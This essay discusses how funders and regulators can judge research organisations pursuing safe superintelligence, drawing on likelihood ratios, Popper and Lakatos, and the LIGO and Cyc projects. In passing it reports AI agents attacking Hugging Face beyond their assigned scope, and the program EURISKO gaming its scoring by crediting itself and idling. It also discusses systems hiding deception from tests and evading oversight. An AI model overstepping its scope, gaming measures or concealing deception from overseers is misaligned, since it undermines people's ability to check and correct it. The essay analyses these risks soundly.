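# Judging the credibility of a research organisation whose goal is distant and hard to test

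## What does it mean to judge a research organisation before its goal can be tested?

The credibility of a research organisation is how far its claims about its own progress deserve belief. Usually people can test these claims by waiting. For example, a company that claims to have a better battery will eventually either sell one or fail to. But some organisations pursue a long-horizon goal, one whose success or failure will show only after many years, and the people who fund, join or regulate them have to judge their credibility well before then.

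Safe superintelligence is an extreme case. Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Making one safe depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling up its systems at full speed for much longer.

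The main cases are three organisations with very different approaches to this goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI, but it turned to alignment within about three years. MIRI now holds that the field is not on track to solve alignment in time and argues for a halt to AI development.

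Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, according to *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024). On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and promises to insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in December 2015 and is now a large commercial business. The first of its three stated priorities is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem.

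### Honesty, competence and direction

Credibility has three parts. Honesty is whether an organisation reports its findings accurately. Competence is whether its people can do the work they have set themselves. Direction is whether that work, if it succeeds, leads towards the stated goal. An organisation can have any two of these and lack the third.

Volkswagen lacked honesty. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. The cars met US standards in the laboratory but gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. The controls worked in the laboratory, so neither skill nor direction was the obvious problem. The case appears in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay about why AI systems may seem safer than they are.

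A lack of competence is a more ordinary problem. A medical team can test a drug that works, report every result faithfully, and still fail to learn whether it works, because the team enrolled too few patients to distinguish the drug's effect from chance.

The early history of encryption is an example of missing direction. Designers built ciphers ad hoc, attackers broke them, and the designers patched them. Many of these people were presumably able and candid, but more patching would not have produced ciphers that lasted. According to RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a new nonprofit whose founders include two prominent cryptographers, modern cryptography began when researchers wrote down exact definitions of security and invented methods that met them under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI has an interest in this account, since it uses it to support its own plan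 to do the same for AI, but the example still shows that a skilled and active field can pursue an approach that won't reach its goal.

Direction is probably the hardest part for an outsider to assess. A false report may come to light, and a weak team tends to produce visibly weak work, but a group working in the wrong direction can publish sound results for years. Direction is also relative to the organisation's stated goal, and whether that goal is worth having is a separate question. If MIRI had achieved its original aim, its direction would have been good by this definition, even though it would have hastened what it now wants to stop.

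### Why waiting for the result fails

Karnofsky writes that he wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. Manufacturers' crash tests give a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers then try the cars where there is little traffic. If a fault still goes unnoticed, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Drug developers similarly test in glassware, then in animals, then in people, and the results at each stage are reasonably predictive of the next.

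The decisive test of research on superintelligence comes late, because superintelligence does not exist until the research is nearly over. Karnofsky compares this to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice. When he wrote, AI systems hardly showed the deceptive behaviour he wanted to study. Pachocki discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to one limit, in that they did not try to manipulate people, but they took other actions outside their assigned scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Researchers therefore now have real misbehaviour to examine, as Karnofsky expected they eventually would. He also expected that by then developers might be moving too fast to have much time to use what they learned.

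The test may also come only once. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". A product recall works because the manufacturer and nearly all of its customers are still around to carry it out, but a system able to take control from people might leave nobody able to correct the failure. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the most fundamental difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that good behaviour has to carry over from safe situations to catastrophic ones without a failure along the way.

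OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a series of steps rather than a single leap. It proposes capability thresholds, with developers having to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. This plan assumes that success at one step tells you something about the next. The disagreement is largely about the size of the gap between the last system that people can test safely and the first that could do irreparable harm. A developer's record with earlier systems is worth a good deal if the gap is small, but may be worth little if it is large. OpenAI's observation that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable is a problem for the stepwise view, since monitoring matters most at the later steps. The company's answer is to make monitorability the main criterion for passing the first threshold.

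Good behaviour in a weaker system might not carry over to a stronger one, and one possible reason is that the weaker system was hiding bad behaviour. If developers change how they train a system and then see fewer deceptive answers, the system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deception or at predicting when its developers would catch it. Cold Takes compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was so good at hiding it.

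A system may also behave well while people can shut it down, but differently once circumstances change and it has a chance to stop them. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because they could run independent tests on the road and could understand the device that produced the false readings. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test on an AI system, because it would mean giving the system a real opportunity to disempower humanity. The inner workings of these systems are also hard to understand.

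MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, adds a route that involves no deceit. As a system gets smarter, it acquires more ways of working things out and may reach conclusions its operators don't want it to reach. MIRI's example is an AI that discovers that the Earth is round. During its earlier tests, the system could not yet draw that conclusion, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing.

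People disagree about how likely any of this is, and nobody can currently calculate it. Pachocki says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training extends to new situations, and that it probably cannot develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The company relies heavily on reading its models' written-out reasoning for signs of trouble, but its evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less dependable. He also says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, that is good news about Astra, but it does much less to establish how Astra's successors will behave.

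### Who has to judge, and what each mistake costs

This is hard even for developers, who can run the tests. Outsiders mostly see what developers choose to show them. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. If a leading laboratory can't tell, a donor or legislator will usually know even less.

Funders decide how much money to commit and whether to commit more. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI while SSI had no product, and that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion for the investment and $8 billion for SSI's total reported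 funding. Nvidia sells the chips on which laboratories train their models, so it could profit from such a deal even if SSI never reaches its goal. MIRI has had thousands of donors, who have no comparable way to benefit if it fails to reach its goal. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, among those who have given at least $500,000.

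Recruits decide where to spend years of their careers. On its website, SSI offers them the chance to do their "life's work". A funder can spread money over ten organisations, but a researcher generally works for one at a time and learns much of what matters about it only after joining.

Regulators decide whether a developer may go ahead and on what conditions. Pachocki wants governments to turn the industry's voluntary commitments into mandatory safety bars, enforced by auditors, public agencies or international bodies. The developer's honesty matters especially to regulators, because so much of their evidence will come from the developer itself.

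The public decides whose warnings and assurances to take seriously, and so what to demand of politicians. People will find it difficult to act on what both MIRI and SSI tell them. MIRI says AI development must stop until someone has solved alignment, whereas SSI says it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while its safety work stays ahead.

Each of these judges can err by supporting a group that is making no progress towards its goal, or by withholding support from one that is.

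Backing an organisation whose approach won't work wastes money and, perhaps more seriously, the time of researchers who are in short supply. It can also falsely reassure other funders or governments, who may leave the problem alone because they think somebody capable is dealing with it. A regulator backs an organisation by permitting its work, and permitting the wrong work could lead to an irreversible accident.

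Underfunding a good group delays its result or prevents it altogether. The team disperses, and whatever it learned but didn't write down is lost. A regulator who holds back a careful developer may also let a careless one take the lead. OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is part of its case for standards that bind everyone. This kind of mistake is much harder to see afterwards, because a failed laboratory leaves accounts and disappointed investors, but nobody can point to the discovery an unfunded one would have made. A funder who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious.

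How sure a judge needs to be that an organisation is on track depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If refusing to fund a group that is on track would do nine times as much harm as funding one that is not, funding makes sense whenever the chance of being on track exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, the chance has to exceed 50%. Two funders who weigh the mistakes differently can therefore agree about an organisation's prospects and still reasonably make opposite decisions.

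### How far a piece of evidence should move the estimate

When the final result is unavailable, judges have to rely on partial evidence and need a way to weigh each piece. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the organisation is on track divided by its probability if it is not.

A milestone is a result named in advance, with a date, that outsiders can check. Suppose that 10% of the groups working on some problem are on track, and that 60% of those groups meet the milestone, against 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio for meeting it is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

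In a hypothetical set of 100 groups, ten are on track, and six of those meet the milestone, as do 18 of the 90 that are not on track. Meeting the milestone therefore raises the probability that a group is on track from 10% to 25%, because six of the 24 groups that meet it are on track. Only four of the 76 groups that miss it are on track, so missing it lowers the probability to about 5%.

The same calculation has a compact form in terms of odds:

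odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is again a probability of 25%. For a miss, the ratio is 40 divided by 80, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 18.

Failure can thus remain the more likely outcome even after an impressive success, because most groups are not on track to begin with. The strength of the evidence depends on how the two rates compare. If 95% of the groups that are on track meet a milestone, and 95% of the rest do too, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. The same is true of anything that any group would produce, such as a website that promises to put safety first. A clean result on a safety test can be almost as uninformative, if a safe system and a skilfully deceptive one would both pass.

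Dishonesty also weakens the evidence. Suppose exaggeration raises the share of off-track groups that claim the milestone from 20% to 40%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and a claimed success raises the probability that a group is on track to only about 14%. This also hurts honest groups, because an outsider who cannot check the claims has to discount theirs too.

The percentages in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Nobody can count how often organisations on track to build a safe superintelligence meet their milestones, because no organisation has built one yet. Estimates have to rely on judgement and on evidence from fields where long projects have already succeeded or failed.

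## What counts as progress before the goal is reached?

Philosophers of science have long worked on a version of this problem, asking how scientists can tell whether a line of work is making progress before they know whether its theories are true.

### Falsifiability, research programmes and time limits

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. One of his favourite examples was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 and could easily have got a result that contradicted Einstein's theory. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Freud and Adler. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he describes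 one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Popper thought that either psychologist could easily explain both men. No outcome supports a theory that fits every outcome equally well, because the likelihood ratio is always 1.

Popper's standard is too harsh if it requires scientists to drop a theory at its first failed prediction. In the early 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of it.

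In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. He allowed scientists to protect the core when something goes wrong by adjusting their other assumptions. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures after they have happened. Lakatos thought Marxism was degenerating because its followers had expected revolution to come first in the most industrialised countries, and explained afterwards why it had come in Russia.

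Paul Feyerabend objected, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), that Lakatos had set no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. In 1859 Le Verrier explained a drift in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan, using the same reasoning that had led him to Neptune. Astronomers searched for decades and found no planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with general relativity. Lakatos's account gives no rule for when astronomers should have stopped searching for Vulcan.

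Lakatos largely conceded the point. He said that scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they kept an honest public record of its failures. But he also thought that journals should refuse their papers and foundations should refuse them money.

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) draws a distinction that is useful to funders, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Scientists who accept a theory treat it as true, and whether they should depends on its whole record of solving problems. They can also pursue a theory they don't yet accept, because they may think it worth working on if it is currently solving problems quickly. A young approach almost always has a worse total record than an established one, so new approaches would rarely get started if scientists pursued only what they accepted.

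Funders of a research organisation have to decide whether its work is worth pursuing. The funder in the earlier example, who needed only a 10% chance of success, could sensibly back a group that would probably fail. Accepting the group's claim to be on track requires much better evidence. A large investment therefore does not show that informed people believe the claim, because the investors may just think that a small chance of success is worth the price.

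### Where organisations differ from theories

Much of this also applies to a research organisation, whose goal and basic approach are something like a hard core. An outsider can ask its leaders what result would make them abandon the approach. When they change a plan after a setback, the outsider can ask whether the revised plan leads to any new prediction that could fail.

Feyerabend's objection is also somewhat weaker here. Even if philosophers can't say when a research programme is beyond recovery, a funder only has to decide how long to keep funding it. The organisation can also set its own limit by stating what it expects to have done and by when.

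Other differences make organisations harder to judge than theories. A failed prediction counts against a theory or one of its auxiliary assumptions, but a missed target may also reflect weak management or a shortage of money. The judge then has to work out whether the miss is evidence about the team's competence or its direction. Organisations can also change their goals while keeping their names, staff and reputations, as MIRI did when it turned from hastening AI to aligning it. An honest change of goal may be admirable, but the old results might have little bearing on the new goal.

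The biggest difference between judging a research organisation and studying a planet is that the organisation knows it is being judged and adjusts what it does and announces.

### Conditions for a useful milestone

A milestone, as defined earlier, is named in advance, dated and checkable by outsiders. To be useful, it must also be a step towards the goal that the organisation would probably miss without real progress.

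Stating a result in advance matters because a group that tries for many results can achieve some by luck. Suppose an on-track group has a 50% chance of achieving some impressive result, and an off-track group has a 5% chance. If a group names the result beforehand and then achieves it, the likelihood ratio is 10. If the group instead tries for 20 such results, all independent, and afterwards announces whichever ones worked, an off-track group has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and an on-track group is almost certain to. Having something to announce then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, even though the announced result is just as impressive.

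A research group can miss a target only if it has set a date for it. Without a date, the group can say "not yet" indefinitely whether or not it is on track, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the fact that it hasn't reported a result.

If outsiders can't tell whether the organisation has met a milestone, they have to take its word, and exaggeration weakens the evidence, as the earlier example showed. "Major progress on alignment by 2028" has a date, but nobody could show that it had been missed. A milestone should name the test, what counts as a pass, and who will have enough access to check.

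Many of the things organisations announce can happen without any scientific progress. A well-connected group can raise a billion dollars, hire 50 researchers and buy many chips whether or not its approach works. It may need all of these inputs, but having them is weak evidence about what it will produce.

Whether a result leads toward the goal is the most difficult condition to check. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, entered a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller with a fleet he had designed with the help of his program EURISKO, and beat every human entrant. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. The tournament had a fixed date and a public result, and the fleet won against people who were trying to beat it. But Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win, and his aim was a program that would keep making discoveries by improving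 its own rules of thumb. EURISKO eventually ran out of discoveries, as its predecessor had.

These conditions conflict. Results that a group can deliver in two years are often far from a goal that is 20 years off, so milestones that are easier to check tend to be less closely connected to the goal. A group that sticks rigidly to its milestones may also keep working on something it has learned is pointless. One reasonable compromise is to let the organisation replace a milestone if it announces the change and its reasons well before the deadline, and to count any unannounced change as a missed milestone.

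### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The more general version, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for raising it.

An early example in software is Lenat's program EURISKO, which scored each of its rules by how much it contributed to valuable discoveries. One rule reached nearly the maximum score because, as Lenat eventually found, it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a promising conjecture. On some nights the program began scoring the absence of errors as highly as discoveries, so it did nothing until morning.

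People can game every condition for a useful milestone. For example, an organisation that gets credit for stating targets in advance can state many, then publicise the few it meets. An outsider should therefore keep a copy of the full list and score every target on it.

If an organisation is judged by whether it meets its deadlines, it can meet them by delivering less. It might also set deadlines that fall after the next funding round, when missing them will matter less.

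If progress is judged by an outside verdict, an organisation can choose a friendly judge or spend months preparing for the particular test. If it is judged by difficulty, the organisation can set a target that looks hard but that it has already met in private. This is easy for a secretive laboratory because outsiders don't know what it has already done. A group that cares mainly about never missing a target will end up attempting nothing, as the program EURISKO did on some nights after it came to value avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries.

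Training a system to improve its score on a measure can also weaken the measure's link to the goal. A low rate of deceptive answers on a test may be a fair sign that an AI system is honest when developers only observe the rate, but a poor sign once they train the system to lower it.

The damage depends on how much people gain from a good score and how easily they can get one without doing the work. The best protection is usually a test whose answer is known to someone else but hidden from the people being tested. Physicists used such a test in the search for gravitational waves.

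### LIGO, where the milestones worked

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) took more than 40 years to get from a paper design to a detection of gravitational waves. These waves are ripples in space that massive bodies, such as a pair of black holes, give off as they circle each other. A passing wave very slightly stretches distances in one direction and shrinks them in another.

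The search for gravitational waves began with a false claim. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them. His detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne each, one in Maryland and another near Chicago. He looked for moments when both vibrated at once. Groups at Bell Labs, IBM, Glasgow, Munich and Moscow built similar detectors and found nothing.

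The sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the field for decades, writes in *Gravity's Shadow* (2004) that Weber also reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and one in Rochester, New York. But the two groups had recorded their data in different time zones, so the signals he had matched were about four hours apart. By the mid-1970s most physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong, though he never accepted this.

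Collins saw a general problem here, which he called the experimenter's regress. Researchers needed a working detector to find out whether there were gravitational waves to detect, but the obvious way to test a detector was to see whether it picked them up.

LIGO's founders had a way to measure progress before they detected any gravitational waves. In 1972 Rainer Weiss of MIT analysed an instrument that would split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms at right angles, and compare them when they returned. He calculated how much each source of noise, such as ground vibration and heat, would disturb the result. Physicists could therefore measure the instrument's noise and use general relativity to calculate how low it needed to be.

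Many astronomers still opposed LIGO. They feared that its cost, then around $200 million, would take money from telescopes, and some objected to calling it an observatory when it might observe nothing. Tony Tyson, who had failed to reproduce Weber's results at Bell Labs, testified to Congress in 1991 that the astronomers he had consulted opposed it by about four to one. Their doubts were reasonable, because the instrument had to be far more sensitive than any prototype and the field's most famous result was wrong. Congress funded LIGO anyway, and the US National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion on it by 2016.

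*LIGO* (1992), by Alex Abramovici and colleagues, plotted the project's target sensitivity for its first detectors and for a more advanced generation. The first target was to sense a change in length of about one part in 10²¹, which over LIGO's four-kilometre arms is about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

The collaboration measured its noise in each observing run and published the results alongside the target, so other physicists could see how far off it still was. It reached the target in November 2005, later than planned.

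The first detectors found no gravitational waves, but this was only weak evidence against the project. The planners had said from the start that the first generation might detect something and that the advanced generation probably would. *Predictions for the rates of compact binary coalescences*, a 2010 paper by the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, gave estimates for collisions between neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. The realistic estimate was 0.02 detections a year for the first detectors and 40 a year for the advanced ones. At the first rate, a working detector has a 98% chance of finding nothing in a year, compared with 100% for a useless one. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so a year without detections should hardly have changed anyone's mind about whether the detectors worked.

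Finding nothing in a year when 40 detections were expected would have been devastating for the project. It could still have pointed to the paper's pessimistic estimate of 0.4 detections a year, which gives a 67% chance of an empty year. Several empty years at full sensitivity would have removed that excuse too. The physics therefore set the kind of time limit that Feyerabend said Lakatos's account lacked.

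The detectors' sensitivity alone did not show that the analysts could recognise a gravitational wave, or that they would avoid seeing one that wasn't there. A small team was therefore allowed to imitate a signal by secretly moving the mirrors. The analysts knew this might happen, but not when. Collins describes two such tests in *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013). In one, in 2007, the analysts noticed the planted signal but were too cautious to call it a discovery.

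On 16 September 2010 the team planted a stronger fake signal. The analysts calculated that noise would produce something like it only about once in 7,000 years, and spent months drafting a paper to announce the discovery. In March 2011 the collaboration opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake. The analysts had passed the test, which was to find the signal and describe it correctly. The test took half a year, but it gave outsiders a reason to trust the collaboration's next signal, and Weber had never been able to give them such a reason.

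The real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, just as LIGO's upgraded detectors were starting up. The two detectors, 3,000 kilometres apart, recorded it within seven milliseconds of each other. After checking that nobody had planted it, the collaboration announced in February 2016 that two black holes had merged. It released the data, so other groups could examine the signal themselves when physicists in Copenhagen questioned the analysis. In August 2017 LIGO and its European partner Virgo detected a neutron-star merger that dozens of telescopes then observed.

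LIGO's leaders were much worse at predicting when someone would detect gravitational waves than at specifying the instrument. Kip Thorne, one of its founders, bet the astronomer Jeremiah Ostriker that it would happen by 2000, and lost. A funder who judged LIGO only by such forecasts might have stopped supporting it.

Some good projects won't look like this. Physicists had strong independent evidence that gravitational waves existed, because a pair of stars discovered in 1974 was losing energy at the rate general relativity predicts. They also had a theory that connected each gain in sensitivity to a greater chance of success. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory. They can measure whether a system gives fewer deceptive answers this year, but nobody can calculate how few would make a superintelligence safe.

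### Cyc, where outsiders could not tell

Lenat concluded from EURISKO that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much by itself. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as statements of logic that a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) gives examples that are too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

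Lenat's plan was to enter this knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough of it to read ordinary text. Cyc would then learn from books and conversation, and finally run its own experiments.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented Cyc as a project for the coming decade. They wrote that the test of their idea about reasoning by analogy would be Cyc's performance "once it has a large enough accumulation of specific knowledge". If Cyc performed badly, its builders could always reply that it did not yet have enough knowledge. But Lenat also made dated forecasts, which can be compared with what happened.

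| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | The team turned to the unstated knowledge that articles take for granted |
| 1990 | The pump primed by 1995 | In 1995 he expected Cyc to start learning by itself within ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 15 million by 2015 |

In 1989 Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, expected that by around 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it. In 2016 he described the project as more or less done, meaning that most of the remaining knowledge belonged to specialised fields. Cyc was not yet learning independently from what it read, however, and according to his last paper, published in 2023, people were still checking each new assertion by hand.

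Some of the changes were reasonable. The team discovered early on that encyclopedia articles leave out the knowledge a machine lacks, so it made sense to stop counting articles. But the replacement measure, the number of assertions, was poor because it would have grown at much the same rate even if the approach were mistaken, as long as somebody paid people to enter them. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu gives the final totals as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

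The cost of adding each assertion to Cyc would have been a better milestone. In the 1985 paper, Lenat and his colleagues argued that Cyc would become easier to add to as it grew, because people could copy and edit what was already there, and Cyc could do some of the editing by analogy. If so, the cost per assertion should have fallen steeply. Based on figures Cycorp released over the years, it was around $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. That is a real improvement, but many industries achieve a sevenfold fall over several decades through practice. The later assertions may also have been easier, since more of them came from customers' specialised fields. A funder who had asked for this figure every year and compared it with a published forecast would have learned more than from the total.

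Hardly any independent experts got to question Cyc directly. One who did was Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, who had a short session with it in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for it. A short session with an early version could not settle much.

*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) explains why Cyc was so difficult to test. Anyone can check a translation program by looking at its translations, but Cyc had no specific task. An outsider who made up problems for it would not know which were fair. Checking whether Cyc's assertions were true would not help much either, since people had written them by hand and nearly all were presumably true. The important question was how much common sense Cyc lacked, and nobody has a list of common sense to compare it with.

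Davis studies common-sense reasoning himself, and thought other researchers might be foolishly neglecting something valuable in the approach. But Cycorp had published surprisingly few examples of what Cyc could do, and the last extensive description of Cyc dated from 1990. Davis could not tell whether the original 400 sample articles were still a goal, let alone how close Cyc was to handling them. As a joke, the publisher of the 1990 book had credited Lenat and his co-author on the dust jacket with a handbook whose second edition would appear in 1997, but even the first edition had not appeared by 2016.

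Davis suggested that if Cycorp disliked other people's tests, it should design its own, as IBM had done with Watson, the system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. But he also thought the long-term significance of Watson's victory was entirely uncertain. Like EURISKO's fleet, it was easy to check but may not have been progress towards any larger goal. Outsiders could not check whether Cyc was making such progress.

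Cyc's defenders have a reasonable case. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc before joining Google, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that the project produced many new ideas, and that most people have benefited from techniques rooted in it, such as ways of representing context. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argues that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes and can't explain its results, whereas Cyc can reason through a problem step by step.

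Cyc also had customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the Cleveland Clinic was working with Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc's technology, to find patients for clinical studies. Lenat later said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful in practice, but the figure comes from the company itself. Davis accepted that customers who had paid the bills for 30 years must have been fairly satisfied, but he couldn't say what their satisfaction meant without knowing how they used Cyc.

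Cycorp's funders may have been satisfied with something other than progress towards general intelligence. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed it in the direction it needed to go. In 2018 he called it the last surviving large expert-system company, but expert systems were the narrow, specialised programs that Cyc was supposed to surpass. By Lakatos's standard the programme was degenerating, because the deadlines and the amount of knowledge required kept changing while the promised learning did not arrive. Language models that acquire much of their knowledge directly from text also count heavily against Lenat's belief that hand-written knowledge had to come first. His defenders can still argue, as he did near the end of his life, that such models would be more reliable with something like Cyc attached.

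For a funder choosing between LIGO and Cyc, the useful difference was that LIGO's intermediate results could have failed publicly. LIGO cost several times as much, but both projects took about as long and missed forecasts of early success, so neither fact would have helped the funder choose.

### What would count as progress for RESI

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, dates from August 2026, so it is far too early to judge whether it has succeeded. It has at least listed what it would regard as progress: exact definitions of what a safe system must do, proofs of what can and cannot be achieved under stated assumptions, new mechanisms with guarantees, findings about how those guarantees combine, and demonstrations that work in real systems. The list has no dates, which is understandable for now because the institute has yet to settle the topics and leaders of its working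 groups.

A definition is the easiest of these to produce and the hardest to assess. Writing it in mathematical notation does not make it the right one. The work of Shafi Goldwasser, one of RESI's founders, suggests a test. In 1982 she and Silvio Micali proposed that an encrypted message should give an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. This rules out any public-key method that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because an eavesdropper who suspects that a message is either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both and see which one matches. The original form of RSA, the best-known method of the time, fails for this reason. An outsider can check whether a new safety definition similarly rules out something that developers currently rely on, and whether researchers outside RESI go on to use it.

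Impossibility results are much easier to check, because other mathematicians can read the proof. They are also a kind of progress that funders tend to undervalue. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond what anyone could learn by running it. They also pointed researchers towards a weaker definition, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to satisfy it under well-studied assumptions.

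An institute can't sensibly promise to prove by next June that something is impossible, since it may turn out to be possible. Some impossibility results are also easy to obtain. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some specified way. Restating this as a theorem about AI safety would be correct, but readers would learn little from it about the particular systems people build.

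A mechanism with a proven guarantee comes closer to meeting all the conditions. Outsiders can check the proof and try to break the mechanism, and such a mechanism is hard to produce by accident. But the guarantee may not cover what matters. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by timing how long a computer took to use them. The mathematics was sound but did not account for timing. A guarantee about an AI system could similarly leave out the way the system does harm. RESI's interest in how guarantees combine is therefore sensible, since a component that is safe alone may not be safe as part of a larger system.

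Demonstrations are the easiest form of progress to put a date on, but also the most exposed to Goodhart's law, because a team can pick the system, the task and the occasion. Even a demonstration run by outsiders will use a system weaker than the one RESI ultimately cares about, so it can be good evidence about superintelligence only if the guarantee does not depend on the system being weak.

RESI also plans to use AI throughout its research, including to write and check proofs, which may well speed up the work. But a count of theorems will become less informative, because groups with poor ideas will also be able to produce correct theorems with little effort. The number of papers could become the same kind of measure for RESI that the number of assertions was for Cyc.

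RESI argues that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people converge on the right questions. This has happened in cryptography, but good questions there have also taken excellent people decades to answer. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman set out the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and RSA followed within about a year. In 1978, researchers proposed computing on data while it stays encrypted, but nobody found a general way to do it until Craig Gentry did in 2009.

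RESI could turn its list into milestones by combining the items. For example, it could commit to publishing, within two years, a definition of safe delegation to an AI agent that at least one widely used method fails to meet, along with a mechanism that meets it. It could then build the mechanism into a working agent and invite outsiders to attack it for six months under terms fixed beforehand. Missing these milestones would not prove the whole approach wrong, and the definition might not capture the real danger even if RESI met them. But a group with only ambition and a good reputation would probably miss them. Readers can apply the same standard to the targets that OpenAI and MIRI have set themselves and to the staged checks that quantum computing firms now face.

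## Have AI organisations met the targets they set themselves?

MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have all published targets for their research or promises about how they will behave. Some of these are now old enough to compare with what happened. In almost every case, the organisation itself decided whether it had met its target.

### MIRI's open problems

In 2015 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Two were how to reason well about mathematical statements that nobody has proved, and how to choose the best available decision given a model of the world and a set of goals. The other three were how a system can learn about an environment it is part of, how to make its goals refer to the right things in the world, and how to reason about the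 behaviour of smarter reasoners. Soares named no outside judge, so MIRI was left to assess its own progress.

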